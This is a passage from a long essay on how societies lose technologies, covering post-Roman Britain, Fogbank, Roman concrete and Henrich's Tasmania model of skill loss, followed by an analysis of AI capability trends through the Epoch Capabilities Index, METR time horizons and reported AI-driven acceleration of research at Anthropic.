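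Antiquity's headline *Britain's economy did not collapse after the Romans left* is too broad for results from one site. Loveluck and colleagues themselves describe "islands" of surviving metalworkers, which could easily have existed in a country without potter's wheels. The study refutes the idea that every industry collapsed around 410, but it doesn't contradict Ward-Perkins's findings about pottery.

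Many historians object to the term "Dark Ages", which goes back to the fourteenth-century poet Petrarch, whose complaint was largely about literature. Peter Brown, the historian most associated with the idea of transformation, argues that the West had never been as rich or commercially united as its monuments suggest, so it had less to lose. Devereaux replies that archaeologists have since found far too much evidence of bulk trade for this to be right. Part of the disagreement arises because historians study different things. In an extract that Friedemann reproduces, Ward-Perkins counts 36 books in an American series on the period, of which 30 are about religion and thought and none focuses on material life.

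The historian Steve Muhlberger, in Book and Sword's *Steve Muhlberger*, suspects that the dispute is about what "civilization" means, and whether it includes the people who died young in the mines. Roman production certainly harmed welfare in one respect. McConnell, Chellman and colleagues (2025), in *Pan-European atmospheric lead pollution, enhanced blood lead levels, and cognitive decline*, estimate that lead pollution from smelting at the empire's height lowered the average IQ across it by 2.5 to 3 points. This is a reason to doubt that the Roman economy was good for everyone, but not to doubt that techniques were lost.

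### Other lost techniques

Greek scribes of the late Bronze Age kept palace accounts in a script called Linear B. When the palaces burned down around 1200 BC, writing disappeared from Greece for about four centuries. Only a small group of palace scribes had known the script, and nobody needed it once there were no palace stores to record. Egyptians, Phoenicians and others kept writing throughout, and the Greeks eventually adapted the Phoenician alphabet. The alphabet was much easier to learn than Linear B because it had about two dozen letters instead of almost ninety signs for syllables. Nobody could read Linear B until Michael Ventris deciphered it in 1952.

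Some of the lost knowledge was more advanced, such as the gearing in the Antikythera mechanism. Divers found this bronze device in 1901 in a ship that sank off a Greek island in the first century BC. Its gears, of which at least thirty survive, modelled the movements of the Sun and Moon, including the Moon's varying speed, and helped the user predict eclipses. Archaeologists know of no later gearing as intricate until European clockmakers built astronomical clocks in the fourteenth century. Simpler geared calendars survive from Byzantium and the Islamic world, however, so the craft didn't vanish completely. People also melted down old bronze, and the only known example of such intricate ancient gearing survived because it sank, so other advanced devices may have existed later without leaving a trace.

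Roman builders made concrete from lime, volcanic ash and lumps of rock, and used it for the dome of the Pantheon in Rome, which is 43 metres wide. Large-scale building in concrete lapsed in the West after the empire. Monks kept copying the work of Vitruvius, a Roman architect who had described the ingredients, but his text was evidently not enough to keep the technique in use. In 2023 a team led by Admir Masic at MIT found that Roman builders had often mixed in quicklime, a highly reactive form of lime, while Vitruvius describes adding water to the lime beforehand. The quicklime left small white lumps in the concrete. When water enters a crack, it dissolves some of this lime, which then recrystallizes and fills the gap. In the team's tests, cracks in concrete made this way sealed within two weeks, while those in ordinary samples stayed open. In 2025 the team reported finding dry quicklime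 already mixed with ash at a Pompeii building site that the eruption of AD 79 had interrupted.

Steel-reinforced concrete can do many things that Roman concrete could not, so the researchers recovered a useful technique from a technology that modern engineers had already surpassed in most respects.

A rich country with good archives can also lose a technique. Workers at a US government plant in Tennessee made Fogbank, a secret material for nuclear warheads, from 1975 to 1989. When the government decided to refurbish the warheads around 2000, the production facility was gone, few records of the process remained and almost everyone who had done the work had left. Engineers built a new facility and followed the old process as well as they could, but the product often failed. They eventually discovered that the original ingredients had contained an essential impurity. Modern purification removed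 it, and the original workers had never known it mattered. The government spent years and, according to its auditors, about $69 million on the problem before production resumed in 2008.

### How people lose a skill

Fogbank and Roman concrete both depended on details that nobody had fully written down. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called this tacit knowledge and summed it up as "we can know more than we can tell." A potter can feel when the clay is too wet but may not be able to explain how. Sometimes, as with Fogbank, even the experts don't know which parts of their routine matter.

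The sociologist Harry Collins studied how technical knowledge spreads by following British laboratories that were trying to build a new type of laser in the early 1970s. No team succeeded using only published articles, and every team that did succeed had spent time with people who had already built one. Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in 1995 that nuclear weapons depend on tacit knowledge in the same way, so a long enough break in designing and testing them could partly "uninvent" them.

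Tacit knowledge survives only while people practise and teach it, which requires enough customers. Suppose a potter with a wheel can make 3,000 pots a year and each household buys five. The potter then needs 600 households within reach. If war, bad roads and a lack of coins cut that number to 100, the potter can sell only 500 pots a year and has to go back to farming. At first, the district has lost only demand. After thirty years without an apprentice, it has lost the skill too, and renewed demand alone will not bring it back. Lost demand can therefore lead to lost knowledge, as probably happened with the potter's wheel in Britain. Experiments and the case of Tasmania provide evidence on how many people it takes to maintain a skill.

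Specialization makes the loss of skills worse. Ward-Perkins argues that as good Roman wares spread through society, they destroyed simpler local industries. Once the specialists had gone, people could not return even to the pre-Roman level, because they had lost those skills too. He finds the same pattern in defence. Romans relied on professional soldiers, and the most successful resistance to the invaders came from the least Romanized areas, such as Brittany and the Basque country.

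### What the losses refute

These cases show that progress is not automatic everywhere. Britain had been part of an advanced economy for more than three centuries, yet in the fifth century its people lost the potter's wheel and went without it for longer than the United States has existed. The losses also count against the assumption that knowledge stays available once discovered, which growth models usually make by representing technology as a stock that people only add to.

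These losses are weaker evidence against a claim about the best technique anywhere in the world, because someone was turning pots, writing and building in mortared stone throughout the period, usually within a few hundred miles. Eastern Asia also had its own booms and slumps. Longman, Ersek and Veres (2020), in *High variability between regional histories of long-term atmospheric Pb pollution*, find that lead pollution there rose again after 1150 and fell suddenly around 1375, after the Yuan dynasty collapsed.

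The strongest candidates for a decline in the world's best technique are the Antikythera mechanism and the Pantheon. Nobody built a wider dome than the Pantheon's until Florence's cathedral dome was completed in 1436, some 1,300 years later. A chart of record dome widths would show only a plateau, but it is doubtful that anyone in 800 could have built another Pantheon. Rulers may not have wanted to pay for one, however, and a few such gaps don't establish that technology as a whole declined worldwide. World population stayed roughly level in these centuries, which fits a pause in technological progress better than a collapse.

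The losses are even weaker evidence about average progress over thousands of years, because an average depends only on the start and the end. Western Europe was far more advanced in 1900 than in AD 100 despite everything it lost in between, so someone who claims that progress is exponential over millennia can accept the whole of Ward-Perkins's account. But this defence makes the claim much less useful for prediction, because we can't use a trend that allows interruptions of 300 or 800 years to predict the next hundred.

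The time needed to recover from a setback also depends on the rate of growth. If a disaster halves the level of technology and growth then resumes at its old rate, recovery takes nearly 1,400 years at 0.05% a year, but 35 years at 2%. A faster-growing civilization can therefore make up for much larger losses, provided that the disaster doesn't also damage its ability to grow. The fall of Rome seems to have damaged that ability in the West, because the trade and towns that had supported specialists disappeared along with the goods.

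These cases don't help us choose between linear, exponential and hyperbolic models of progress. Any of the three models can include a term for loss, and the archaeological record is too patchy to measure the growth curve before or after the decline.

### Printing, copying and supply chains

Singularitarians can reply that the ancient world lost knowledge because it had so few copies of each book. Sophocles wrote more than 120 plays, and seven survive complete. If each copy of a book has a 90% chance of perishing over several centuries, the chance of losing all of ten copies is about 35%. With 300 copies, a normal early print run, it is less than one in a trillion. This assumes the copies perish independently, which is more plausible when they are in many different cities. The internet has since made copying almost free, and people in every rich country can use the same manuals.

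This argument is convincing for knowledge that people can write down, but less so for tacit knowledge, as Fogbank shows. Video helps preserve tacit knowledge, and so does automation, because copying a program that performs a task also copies the skill. Kurzweil similarly lists the ease of sharing knowledge among the advantages of machines over people. The world also has many more specialists than the Roman Empire did, in more places, so one country's collapse would now destroy few skills completely.

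The counterargument is that automated skills still need machines, and those machines depend on long chains of specialists. Romans depended on potters and traders who might live hundreds of miles away, but Ward-Perkins thinks we have gone much further in "specialization and helplessness". The most advanced computer chips, for example, require lithography machines that only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, can make. Each machine has more than 100,000 parts, many of them from suppliers with few or no rivals. A file describing such a machine would be of little use without those suppliers.

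Long supply chains create more ways to lose a skill, but duplicate suppliers can more than compensate for this. Suppose a product needs 100 different suppliers, each with a 0.1% chance per year of failing in a way that nobody can quickly repair. The chance that at least one fails in a given year is almost 10%. If every supplier has an equally good and fully independent rival, the chance that both members of at least one pair fail in the same year is about 0.01%.

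Recovery would depend largely on whether the failures were independent. When one link breaks in a world that otherwise works, people can usually repair it, as American engineers did with Fogbank. A war or pandemic that disrupted trade everywhere could break many links at once, including the ones needed to repair the others. The English could replace their lost masons and glassmakers because Gaul still had some. After a worldwide breakdown, there might be no such place. The survivors would have far better libraries than anyone in the fifth century, but they would have to relearn much of the practical work by trial and error.

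## Experiments and models of how skills are gained and lost

Skills that people learn mainly by watching others can disappear when too few people practise them, as potters' skills probably did in post-Roman Britain. Anthropologists have tried to work out how many people are needed to preserve a skill. Much of their argument is about Tasmania, where a few thousand people lived without outside contact for about ten thousand years.

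### What Tasmanians stopped making

People walked to Tasmania from mainland Australia about 34,000 years ago. Rising seas flooded this route 12,000 to 10,000 years ago, leaving a strait 200 km wide. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, reports that Tasmanians had only about 24 kinds of tool when Europeans arrived. Mainlanders across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including nets, boomerangs and barbed spears.

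Some of this difference came from loss. At the Rocky Cape site, stone tools outnumbered bone tools by 3 to 1 about 7,000 years ago and by 15 to 1 about 4,000 years ago. Bone tools disappeared around 3,500 years ago. Fish bones, which had been common, disappeared from sites all over the island by 3,800 years ago, and Europeans later found that Tasmanians were disgusted by the idea of eating fish. Their ancestors had lived through the ice age there and had probably used some of the bone tools to make clothes, so Henrich thinks the Tasmanians had also lost the ability to make warm clothing.

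The evidence for other losses is weaker. Everett Bassett has argued that the fish bones came from the stomachs of seals that people butchered, though this doesn't explain why seal bones continue after fish bones stop. Tasmanians may never have had boomerangs or nets, since mainlanders could have invented theirs after the sea rose. Stone tools improved during the isolation, so there was no general decline.

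### Henrich's model

Henrich's explanation is that the rising sea left Tasmanians with too few people to learn from. In his model, N people each have some level of a skill, and every learner in the next generation tries to copy the most skilled of them. Learners typically fall short of that person by α (alpha), but their results vary by an amount that depends on β (beta), so a few lucky ones do better.

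The best of N people is better than the average by about β·ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. The average copy is worse than the best by α − 0.577β. (The 0.577 comes from the lopsided bell curve that Henrich uses for copying errors.) Average skill therefore changes in each generation by

−α + β·(0.577 + ln N)

This is positive only if N is above a critical size:

N* = e^(α/β − 0.577)

The table compares an easier skill with a harder one, with β set to 1.

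| Learners | Change per generation, easier skill (α = 5) | Change per generation, harder skill (α = 8) |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | +3.9 | +0.9 |
| 1,000 | +2.5 | −0.5 |
| 100 | +0.2 | −2.8 |
| Critical size | 83 | 1,670 |

With α = 8, only about one learner in 3,000 surpasses the teacher. A population of 4,000 will usually contain such a learner in each generation, but a population of 1,000 usually won't. If the population falls from 4,000 to 1,000, the harder skill starts to decline while the easier one keeps improving, but more slowly. This would explain how Tasmanians could lose some techniques while their stone tools got better. People might keep reinventing a lost skill, but it wouldn't last, because the next generation would copy it badly.

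When N is constant, skill changes by the same amount each generation, so progress and decline are both linear in the model's units. Adding people also helps less than it does in most growth models, because doubling the number of learners adds only 0.69β to the gain per generation, whatever the population's size.

### Does the model explain Tasmania?

Henrich starts from an estimate of 4,000 Tasmanians at the time of European contact. He leaves out children and older people, and men and women did different work, so about 800 to 1,000 people could learn any particular skill. In his model, a group of that size can sustain skills for which α/β is below roughly 7.4. But nobody knows this ratio for Tasmanian bone tools or clothing, so the model shows only that the losses could have happened this way.

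Adrian Bell has since estimated α and β for women in Tonga who were learning a traditional weaving technique. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues report in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* that, by his estimates, losses are quite plausible if the teachers aren't skilled enough. Tongans had lost this technique after European contact and began to reconstruct it from a tattered museum specimen.

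Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) make the most direct attack on Henrich's account of Tasmania in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*. They argue that bone points are the only artefacts Tasmanians are known to have given up, and that these were easy to make. The maker broke a long bone and rubbed the end on a rough surface. Tasmanians went on weaving baskets, building bark canoes and mining ochre, all of which are harder. This is a serious problem for Henrich's model, which predicts that people lose the hardest skills first.

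Henrich and colleagues left their discussion of Tasmania for a separate paper, but added that one should consider the whole set of skills a tool belongs to. If people used bone points to sew fitted clothes, they lost the skill of tailoring, which is harder than sharpening a bone. The two sides also disagree about the canoes, which Vaesen and colleagues call seaworthy and Henrich describes as crude rafts that women often had to pull along by swimming beside them.

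Some archaeologists argue that Tasmanians stopped needing these things because grease and ochre protected the skin better than clothing, or because seals and seabirds made fishing not worth the effort. Henrich answers by comparing the Tasmanians with the people of Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America. The Fuegians lived in a similar but colder climate, and had sewn clothes, nets, fishing lines and bone-tipped arrows that took 14 steps to make. They were also at least twice as numerous and had contact with larger groups to the north. The comparison suggests that the climate is unlikely to have made all these tools useless. But it involves only two places, and it doesn't show whether the Tasmanians lost a particular tool or never had it.

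### Laboratory tests

Experiments can vary the size of a group while keeping everything else the same. Nature published two such experiments in 2013. In one, Maxime Derex and colleagues had 366 male students play a computer game in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. The players watched demonstrations of how to make an arrowhead and a fishing net. The net was harder to make but earned more points, which were worth money. After each attempt, players saw the others' scores and could study one other player's method.

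By the end, some groups were making only arrowheads. The observed figures here are derived from Derex (2014), in *Derex et al. reply*. The last column shows the figures expected if each player independently had an 80% chance of making only arrowheads.

| Group size | Groups | Groups with only arrowheads | Share | Expected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15 | 8 | 53% | 64% |
| 4 | 12 | 5 | 42% | 41% |
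| 8 | 12 | 2 | 17% | 17% |
| 16 | 12 | 1 | 8% | 3% |

Larger groups kept the net far more often, but only about as often as expected from their having more members. In *Group size and cultural complexity*, Andersson and Read (2014) argued from the same data that larger groups actually did worse than smaller ones. Derex replied that individuals in larger groups were slightly more likely to make nets, though the difference was not statistically significant. He added that group size is supposed to matter mainly because larger groups have more chances for someone to succeed. That is true of Henrich's model, but the experiment gives little evidence that players in larger groups learned any better. The 80% figure was also estimated from the same data, so the match in the table is partly guaranteed.

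Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues (2014) varied the number of teachers instead. In their first experiment, people learned to reproduce a picture with image-editing software and passed on what they knew over ten generations of participants. Learners who could study the work of five people from the previous generation got steadily better, while those who could study only one person's work did not improve. In the second experiment, the researchers trained the first generation to tie difficult knots. Skill then declined in both conditions, but faster among learners with one teacher. In the last generation of each experiment, every participant with five teachers did better than every participant with one.

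In *An experimental demonstration of the effect of group size on cultural accumulation*, Kempe and Mesoudi found much the same with 80 people who solved jigsaw puzzles in ten chains. Performance improved when people saw three earlier attempts, but not when they saw one.

*Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* reports the opposite result for paper planes. Flight distance improved over the generations when each person saw one earlier plane, but not when they saw two or four. People who worked alone improved about as much as those who saw one plane. The extra examples may have overloaded people's memory. A paper plane is also easy to improve by trial and error, so people gain less from a good teacher.

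These experiments show that more teachers can help people build up a skill and slow its loss, at least for some tasks. But we can't infer from them how many people it takes to develop and keep a real skill. The groups had at most 16 members and the chains at most ten generations, each lasting minutes or hours. By contrast, a hunter who copies a net badly can practise for years and go back to ask the maker. A civilisation also has books, schools and full-time specialists, and none of these experiments tested whether those make the number of people less important.

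### Population and toolkits in real societies

If Henrich is right, larger societies should have more complex tools. Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that tested this alongside another possible cause, such as how often people moved or how risky their food supply was. Only two of the eight supported the link. One covered ten groups of fishers and farmers in Oceania. The other, *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013), found that larger populations had more tools, and more complex ones, across 40 farming and herding groups. In four of the studies that found no effect of population, only environmental risk predicted complexity.

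Henrich and colleagues reply that most of these negative studies counted the people in a single band or tribe, when they should have counted everyone who shares knowledge. One study treated nine Shoshone groups in western North America as separate populations, although Shoshone groups intermarried and held rituals together. Several studies also took their population figures from the same source, whose figures often differ from those in better sources. Of 15 Californian and neighbouring groups that appear in both this source and a more careful review, the numbers match for only one. For another, the figures are 360 and 3,900.

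Population data this poor could easily hide a real effect. But the reply makes the theory harder to test. Researchers rarely know how many people shared knowledge in a past society, and if they can always blame a negative result on a bad count, only positive results will seem to matter. Vaesen and colleagues also point out that larger societies have more specialists, and specialization alone might explain their better tools.

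Their objection to the assumption that everyone copies the best practitioner is weaker. Studies of small societies often find that children learn mostly from their parents, and if they learned only from their parents, population size would make no difference. But Henrich's 2004 paper already covers the case where people learn from both. If they copy the best practitioner only a tenth of the time, skill changes a tenth as fast, but the critical population size is the same. Vaesen had himself concluded in an earlier paper, *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography* (2012), that Henrich's model "largely withstands" changes to its assumptions, with some qualifications.

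The definition of complexity is a bigger problem. In Henrich's model, a complex skill is one that is hard to copy. Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes (2014), in *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture*, instead defined complexity by how strongly the parts of a technology depend on one another, and found that population mattered much less. The more recent *Through Time and Across Traits* proposes counting features that archaeologists can check, such as a tool's separate parts and the steps in making it. This would let both sides measure the same thing, though it doesn't test the effect of population.

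Recent evidence from other parts of culture is mixed too. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* reviews work in which technological innovation rises with population, but music and language don't clearly change faster in larger populations. It also cites theoretical work in which how a population is connected matters more than its size. *Insights into drivers of mobility and cultural dynamics of African hunter–gatherers* reports a simulation of hunter-gatherer groups in which the correlation between population and complexity was 0.27 when the groups rarely adopted one another's ideas and 0.47 when they often did.

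But more contact isn't always better. Derex and Robert Boyd compared groups of the same size and found that partly separated groups reached complex solutions that fully connected ones never did. When everyone could see the best current answer, they all copied it and stopped exploring alternatives. So the evidence suggests that the number of people who share ideas matters, but it doesn't support a simple rule that larger populations have better technology.

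### One process with plateaus, bursts and collapses

Henrich's model follows one skill at a time, and its curve is smooth. Oren Kolodny, Nicole Creanza and Marcus Feldman (2015), in "Evolution in leaps", modelled a whole toolkit. In their model, people make rare breakthroughs, such as the first net. Each breakthrough makes related inventions possible, such as floats, weights and better knots, which follow quickly. People also combine existing tools into new ones and forget some of the tools they have.

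Suppose a population makes one breakthrough every 1,000 years on average, and ten related tools follow each one within a century. Archaeologists would see long plateaus broken by short bursts, even though the chance of a breakthrough never changed. If most new tools instead come from combining old ones, growth can be roughly exponential, as in Basnet and Magee's model.

Losses can also be sudden. If only a few healers know a society's medicines, an epidemic that kills them wipes out all that knowledge at once. A change in climate can make many tools useless at the same time, and people then stop teaching others how to make them.

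In *Greater than the sum of its parts?*, which extends the model to several populations, larger populations innovate more and forget less. If tools in the example last 5,000 years on average, and we ignore combinations, the toolkit settles at about 55 tools. Halving the population halves both the rate of invention and the average time a tool lasts, so the toolkit eventually shrinks to about 14. Contact between two populations can also set off a burst, as each gains the other's tools and starts combining them with its own.

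A burst in the record therefore doesn't show that people became cleverer or that their environment changed, and a plateau doesn't show that progress has ended. But the model is hard to refute from the record, because it can produce nearly any pattern. In a follow-up, *Game-Changing Innovations*, the three researchers accept that waiting times between breakthroughs may account for the smaller and more frequent bursts, but are less likely to account for the great upheavals. They propose that the upheavals come from inventions that change the process of innovation itself. Better ways of getting food, for example, can support a larger population, which then invents more, as in Kremer's model.

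### When a temporary shock causes a lasting loss

Shekhar Aiyar, Carl-Johan Dalgaard and Omer Moav (2008) explain how techniques can be lost even when people copy them without error. In their model, a larger population allows a finer division of labour, which makes more specialized techniques worth using. The higher output then supports more people. If a plague or a run of bad harvests shrinks the economy, some of these techniques are no longer worth using and are lost, such as the skill of a potter with too few customers.

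After the shock, output and population can return to their old levels only once people have slowly rediscovered the techniques that went out of use for a whole generation. The size of a shock is therefore a poor predictor of how long the setback lasts, because much depends on how many techniques were lost this way.

Henrich's theory predicts that the skills most vulnerable to loss are those that are hardest to copy, while the economists' theory predicts that they are those that need the most customers, even if they are easy to learn. Neither theory explains the loss of the Tasmanian bone points very well if the points were as simple as Vaesen and colleagues say, because people could have reinvented them whenever they wanted them. In that case, the most likely explanation is that people no longer wanted them.

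Specialization also makes Henrich's equation harder to apply to the modern world. N is the number of people who learn a particular skill, not the number of people alive, so a world of eight billion can have many skills that only a few hundred people practise. Vaesen and colleagues point out that specialists make more complex things even though each craft has fewer learners, because they have more time to practise. This would mean a lower α in the equation. With β = 1, reducing α from 8 to 5 lowers the critical number of learners from about 1,670 to 83. Training, manuals and precise instruments probably also lower α, which would let small groups of experts maintain skills far harder than any practised in Tasmania.

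## Measurements of AI capability

Archaeologists can rarely tell whether a group's tools improved smoothly or in bursts, because so few survive. The record of AI progress is much denser, because companies release new models every few weeks and researchers test many of them on the same tasks. The main difficulty is finding a scale that covers both weak and strong models.

Most tests of AI are benchmarks, fixed sets of questions or tasks on which a model scores between 0% and 100%. A benchmark can't distinguish well between models that all score close to 0% or all score close to 100%, so no single benchmark can track progress for long. To measure progress over longer periods, researchers have combined many benchmarks into one index or rated each task by how long it takes a person.

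### The capabilities index

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method behind the index that the research group Epoch AI keeps up to date. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-curve:

score = σ(α·(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how quickly scores rise as models improve. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the difficulty. With α = 1, it scores 73% when its capability is one unit above the difficulty and 88% when it is two units above.

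Because C and D cannot be observed directly, a computer searches for the values that best reproduce the known scores. The original paper used 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The method can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. If models X and Y were both tested on an easy benchmark, and Y and Z were both tested on a hard one, Y's two scores connect X with Z.

The scale's zero and unit size are arbitrary. Adding the same amount to every capability C and difficulty D changes none of the predicted scores. Ho and colleagues put zero at the difficulty of one old benchmark, while the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. A single number also doesn't show specialization. Claude models, for example, scored higher on a programming benchmark than their index predicted, and several scored lower than predicted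 on a benchmark that includes images.

On the original scale, the best models gained about 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67. The trend was roughly linear, even though the calculation did not use the models' release dates.

### The time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete, based on how long those tasks take human experts. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays experts to carry out tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to an AI model and fits an S-curve to the model's chance of success, which falls as the tasks take humans longer. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives it a 50% chance of success.

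The horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the AI works on them. AI is usually several times faster than a person on tasks it completes. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on two-hour tasks overall, but its chance of success varies from task to task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

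The curve that METR fits has almost the same form as the index:

chance of success = σ(β·(ln h − ln t))

Here h is the model's horizon, t is the time an expert needs, and β sets how steeply success falls. The logarithm of the horizon plays the part of capability, and the logarithm of the human time plays the part of difficulty. So it isn't surprising that Ho and colleagues found a close relation between the two measures, with the horizon in minutes:

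h = e^(3.69·C − 4.58)

Every gain of 0.19 units on the index doubles the horizon. A steady gain of 0.55 units a year multiplies the horizon by 7.6 annually, doubling it about every four months. Linear growth in the index therefore corresponds to exponential growth in the horizon, so people who call AI progress linear and people who call it exponential may be describing the same results.

### How fast the horizon has grown

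METR's original study, published in March 2025, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the trend with 228 tasks instead of 170. *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard* charts METR's later fit, which covers models released up to April 2026.

| Period | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | With models up to April 2026 |
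|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 188 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 129 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | – |

A horizon that doubles every 196 days grows 3.6-fold a year, and one that doubles every 129 days grows about sevenfold. The horizon seems to have grown faster in recent years, but changing the tasks accounts for part of the difference. Testing the same models on the new tasks lowered the estimate for one version of GPT-4 from 8.5 minutes to 3.6 and raised the estimate for GPT-5 from 138 minutes to 214, which makes the line between them steeper.

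The estimates are least certain for the best models. METR had only 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, and it had timed people on just five of them. Its interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from under three hours to over twelve. After Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, the newsletter Understanding AI pointed out that the apparent acceleration of those months might be a statistical artefact. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

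Training data may also have included some of the answers. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that about a third of the tasks in METR's main collection have public solutions. That could raise the scores, but it would make progress falsely appear to accelerate only if newer models had gained more from it than older ones.

### Epoch AI's eight curves

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) compares how well eight curves fit four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. One curve is a straight line, another is a line that can bend once, and a third consists of two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The other five bend upwards, and the steepest is a hyperbola. Reasoning models are trained to work through a problem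 at length before they answer, and the first was OpenAI's o1-preview, in September 2024.

Epoch AI used hindcasting to compare the curves' forecasts up to six months ahead. The two separate lines predicted best on three of the four measures. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Unlike a hyperbola, this pattern implies a steady pace after the jump.

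However, several of the upward-bending curves also did well on each measure, so the data can't rule out continuing acceleration. The two lines also had the advantage of hindsight, because Epoch AI chose the curves knowing that reasoning models had arrived, and a forecaster in early 2024 could not have drawn the second line.

A single straight line gave the best predictions on WeirdML. Models get only five attempts at each task and can't use outside tools, and companies may not have trained them for such conditions. But the WeirdML data cover only about a year before reasoning models, so a change in the trend would be hard to detect. The three measures that showed acceleration consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can use those checks in training. The acceleration may therefore be much weaker in work that is harder to check.

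The size of the acceleration also depends on the starting date. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found that the best ECI score had grown 90% faster since April 2024 than before. In the scores published with it, the record rose from 127 in April 2024 to 154 in November 2025, or about 17 points a year. In the period before April 2024, it rose by 4 points a year if measured from March 2022, but by 8 if measured from December 2021. Moving the start by three months changes a fourfold acceleration into a twofold one. If the acceleration did begin in April 2024, reasoning can't be the whole explanation, because the first reasoning model came out five months later.

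### The S-curve dispute

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) drew the opposite conclusion from METR's data in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* In February they fitted an S-curve to the horizons of 15 leading models. On that curve, growth stopped speeding up and began to slow on 6 June 2025, eight months earlier.

An S-curve reaches half its ceiling at its turning point. The best horizons around that date were a little over 100 minutes, so the fitted curve implies a ceiling of about three and a half hours. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025 and not among the 15 models, already had an estimated horizon of nearly five hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about twelve hours in the month the paper appeared. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* ranks the paper first in a "Sigmoid Misidentification Hall Of Fame", ahead of repeated official forecasts that the growth of solar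 power would level off.

The fit went wrong partly because Ge and colleagues minimized the squared error in minutes, whereas METR fits the logarithm of the horizon. With squared error in minutes, a 10% error on the best model's 173 minutes counts ten times as much as predicting double GPT-4's five minutes. The curve therefore followed the last few models closely, and the first five years, which contain most of the doublings, had almost no influence on it. METR also cautions that the early part of an S-curve looks exponential, so small changes in the data can produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

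Ge and colleagues said they wanted to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to make a rigorous forecast, and they considered continued exponential growth plausible. They also proposed a second model, in which an AI system's horizon depends on the product of its basic ability and its reasoning, each following its own S-curve. The curve for basic ability had its turning point in November 2024, and the curve for reasoning was due to reach its own in June 2026. Under this model, growth looks roughly exponential while new techniques keep arriving, and levels off if they stop. This resembles Kurzweil's cascade of S-curves, except that the techniques multiply each other's effects.

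Results from later AI models rule out the single S-curve but not this second model. METR's tasks can't show whether the horizon's growth slowed after June 2026, because the best AI models had already reached the limit of what those tasks can measure.

Astral Codex Ten suggests that anyone who has no idea what drives a trend should expect it to last about as long again as it has so far. Under this rule, if AI's trend began seven years ago, the chance that it lasts at least t more years is 7/(7 + t), so the chance that it ends within two years is 22%. The rule is a reasonable starting point, but people know something about what drives AI progress, including the cost of chips and how much of the research AI now does.

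### Anthropic's pace of development

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* draws on internal data from Anthropic, a leading AI company and the developer of Claude, and on interviews with about 15 employees. METR's staff studied the data and held the interviews between 12 August and 29 October, and published their conclusions on 5 November. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, quotes these conclusions at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

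Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had gained points on the company's own version of the ECI at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. According to a passage quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, the company made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before. METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

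METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, did not cause the current acceleration. It attributed most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in research. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's estimate of that share as about 80%, with a lot of uncertainty. If the pace doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would have been about 1.2 times the old one, so AI would have sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7.

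Employees thought it helped them far more than that. In informal polls, users of the best internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. Even if the estimates were accurate, faster individual work might not speed up the whole company, because people may still have to wait for experiments to finish.

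Some of the evidence comes from models that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz notes that the public models alone could show a single step up, at a model called Mythos, with no change in the pace before or after. The internal models make a lasting change in the pace more plausible. METR also thought it might be overstating the acceleration, because the index concentrates on tasks that are easy to check and because growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. It might be understating the acceleration if AI is taking over more research tasks. The evidence doesn't establish that AI research can now accelerate without outside help, since people still led the work and the company's resources were growing.

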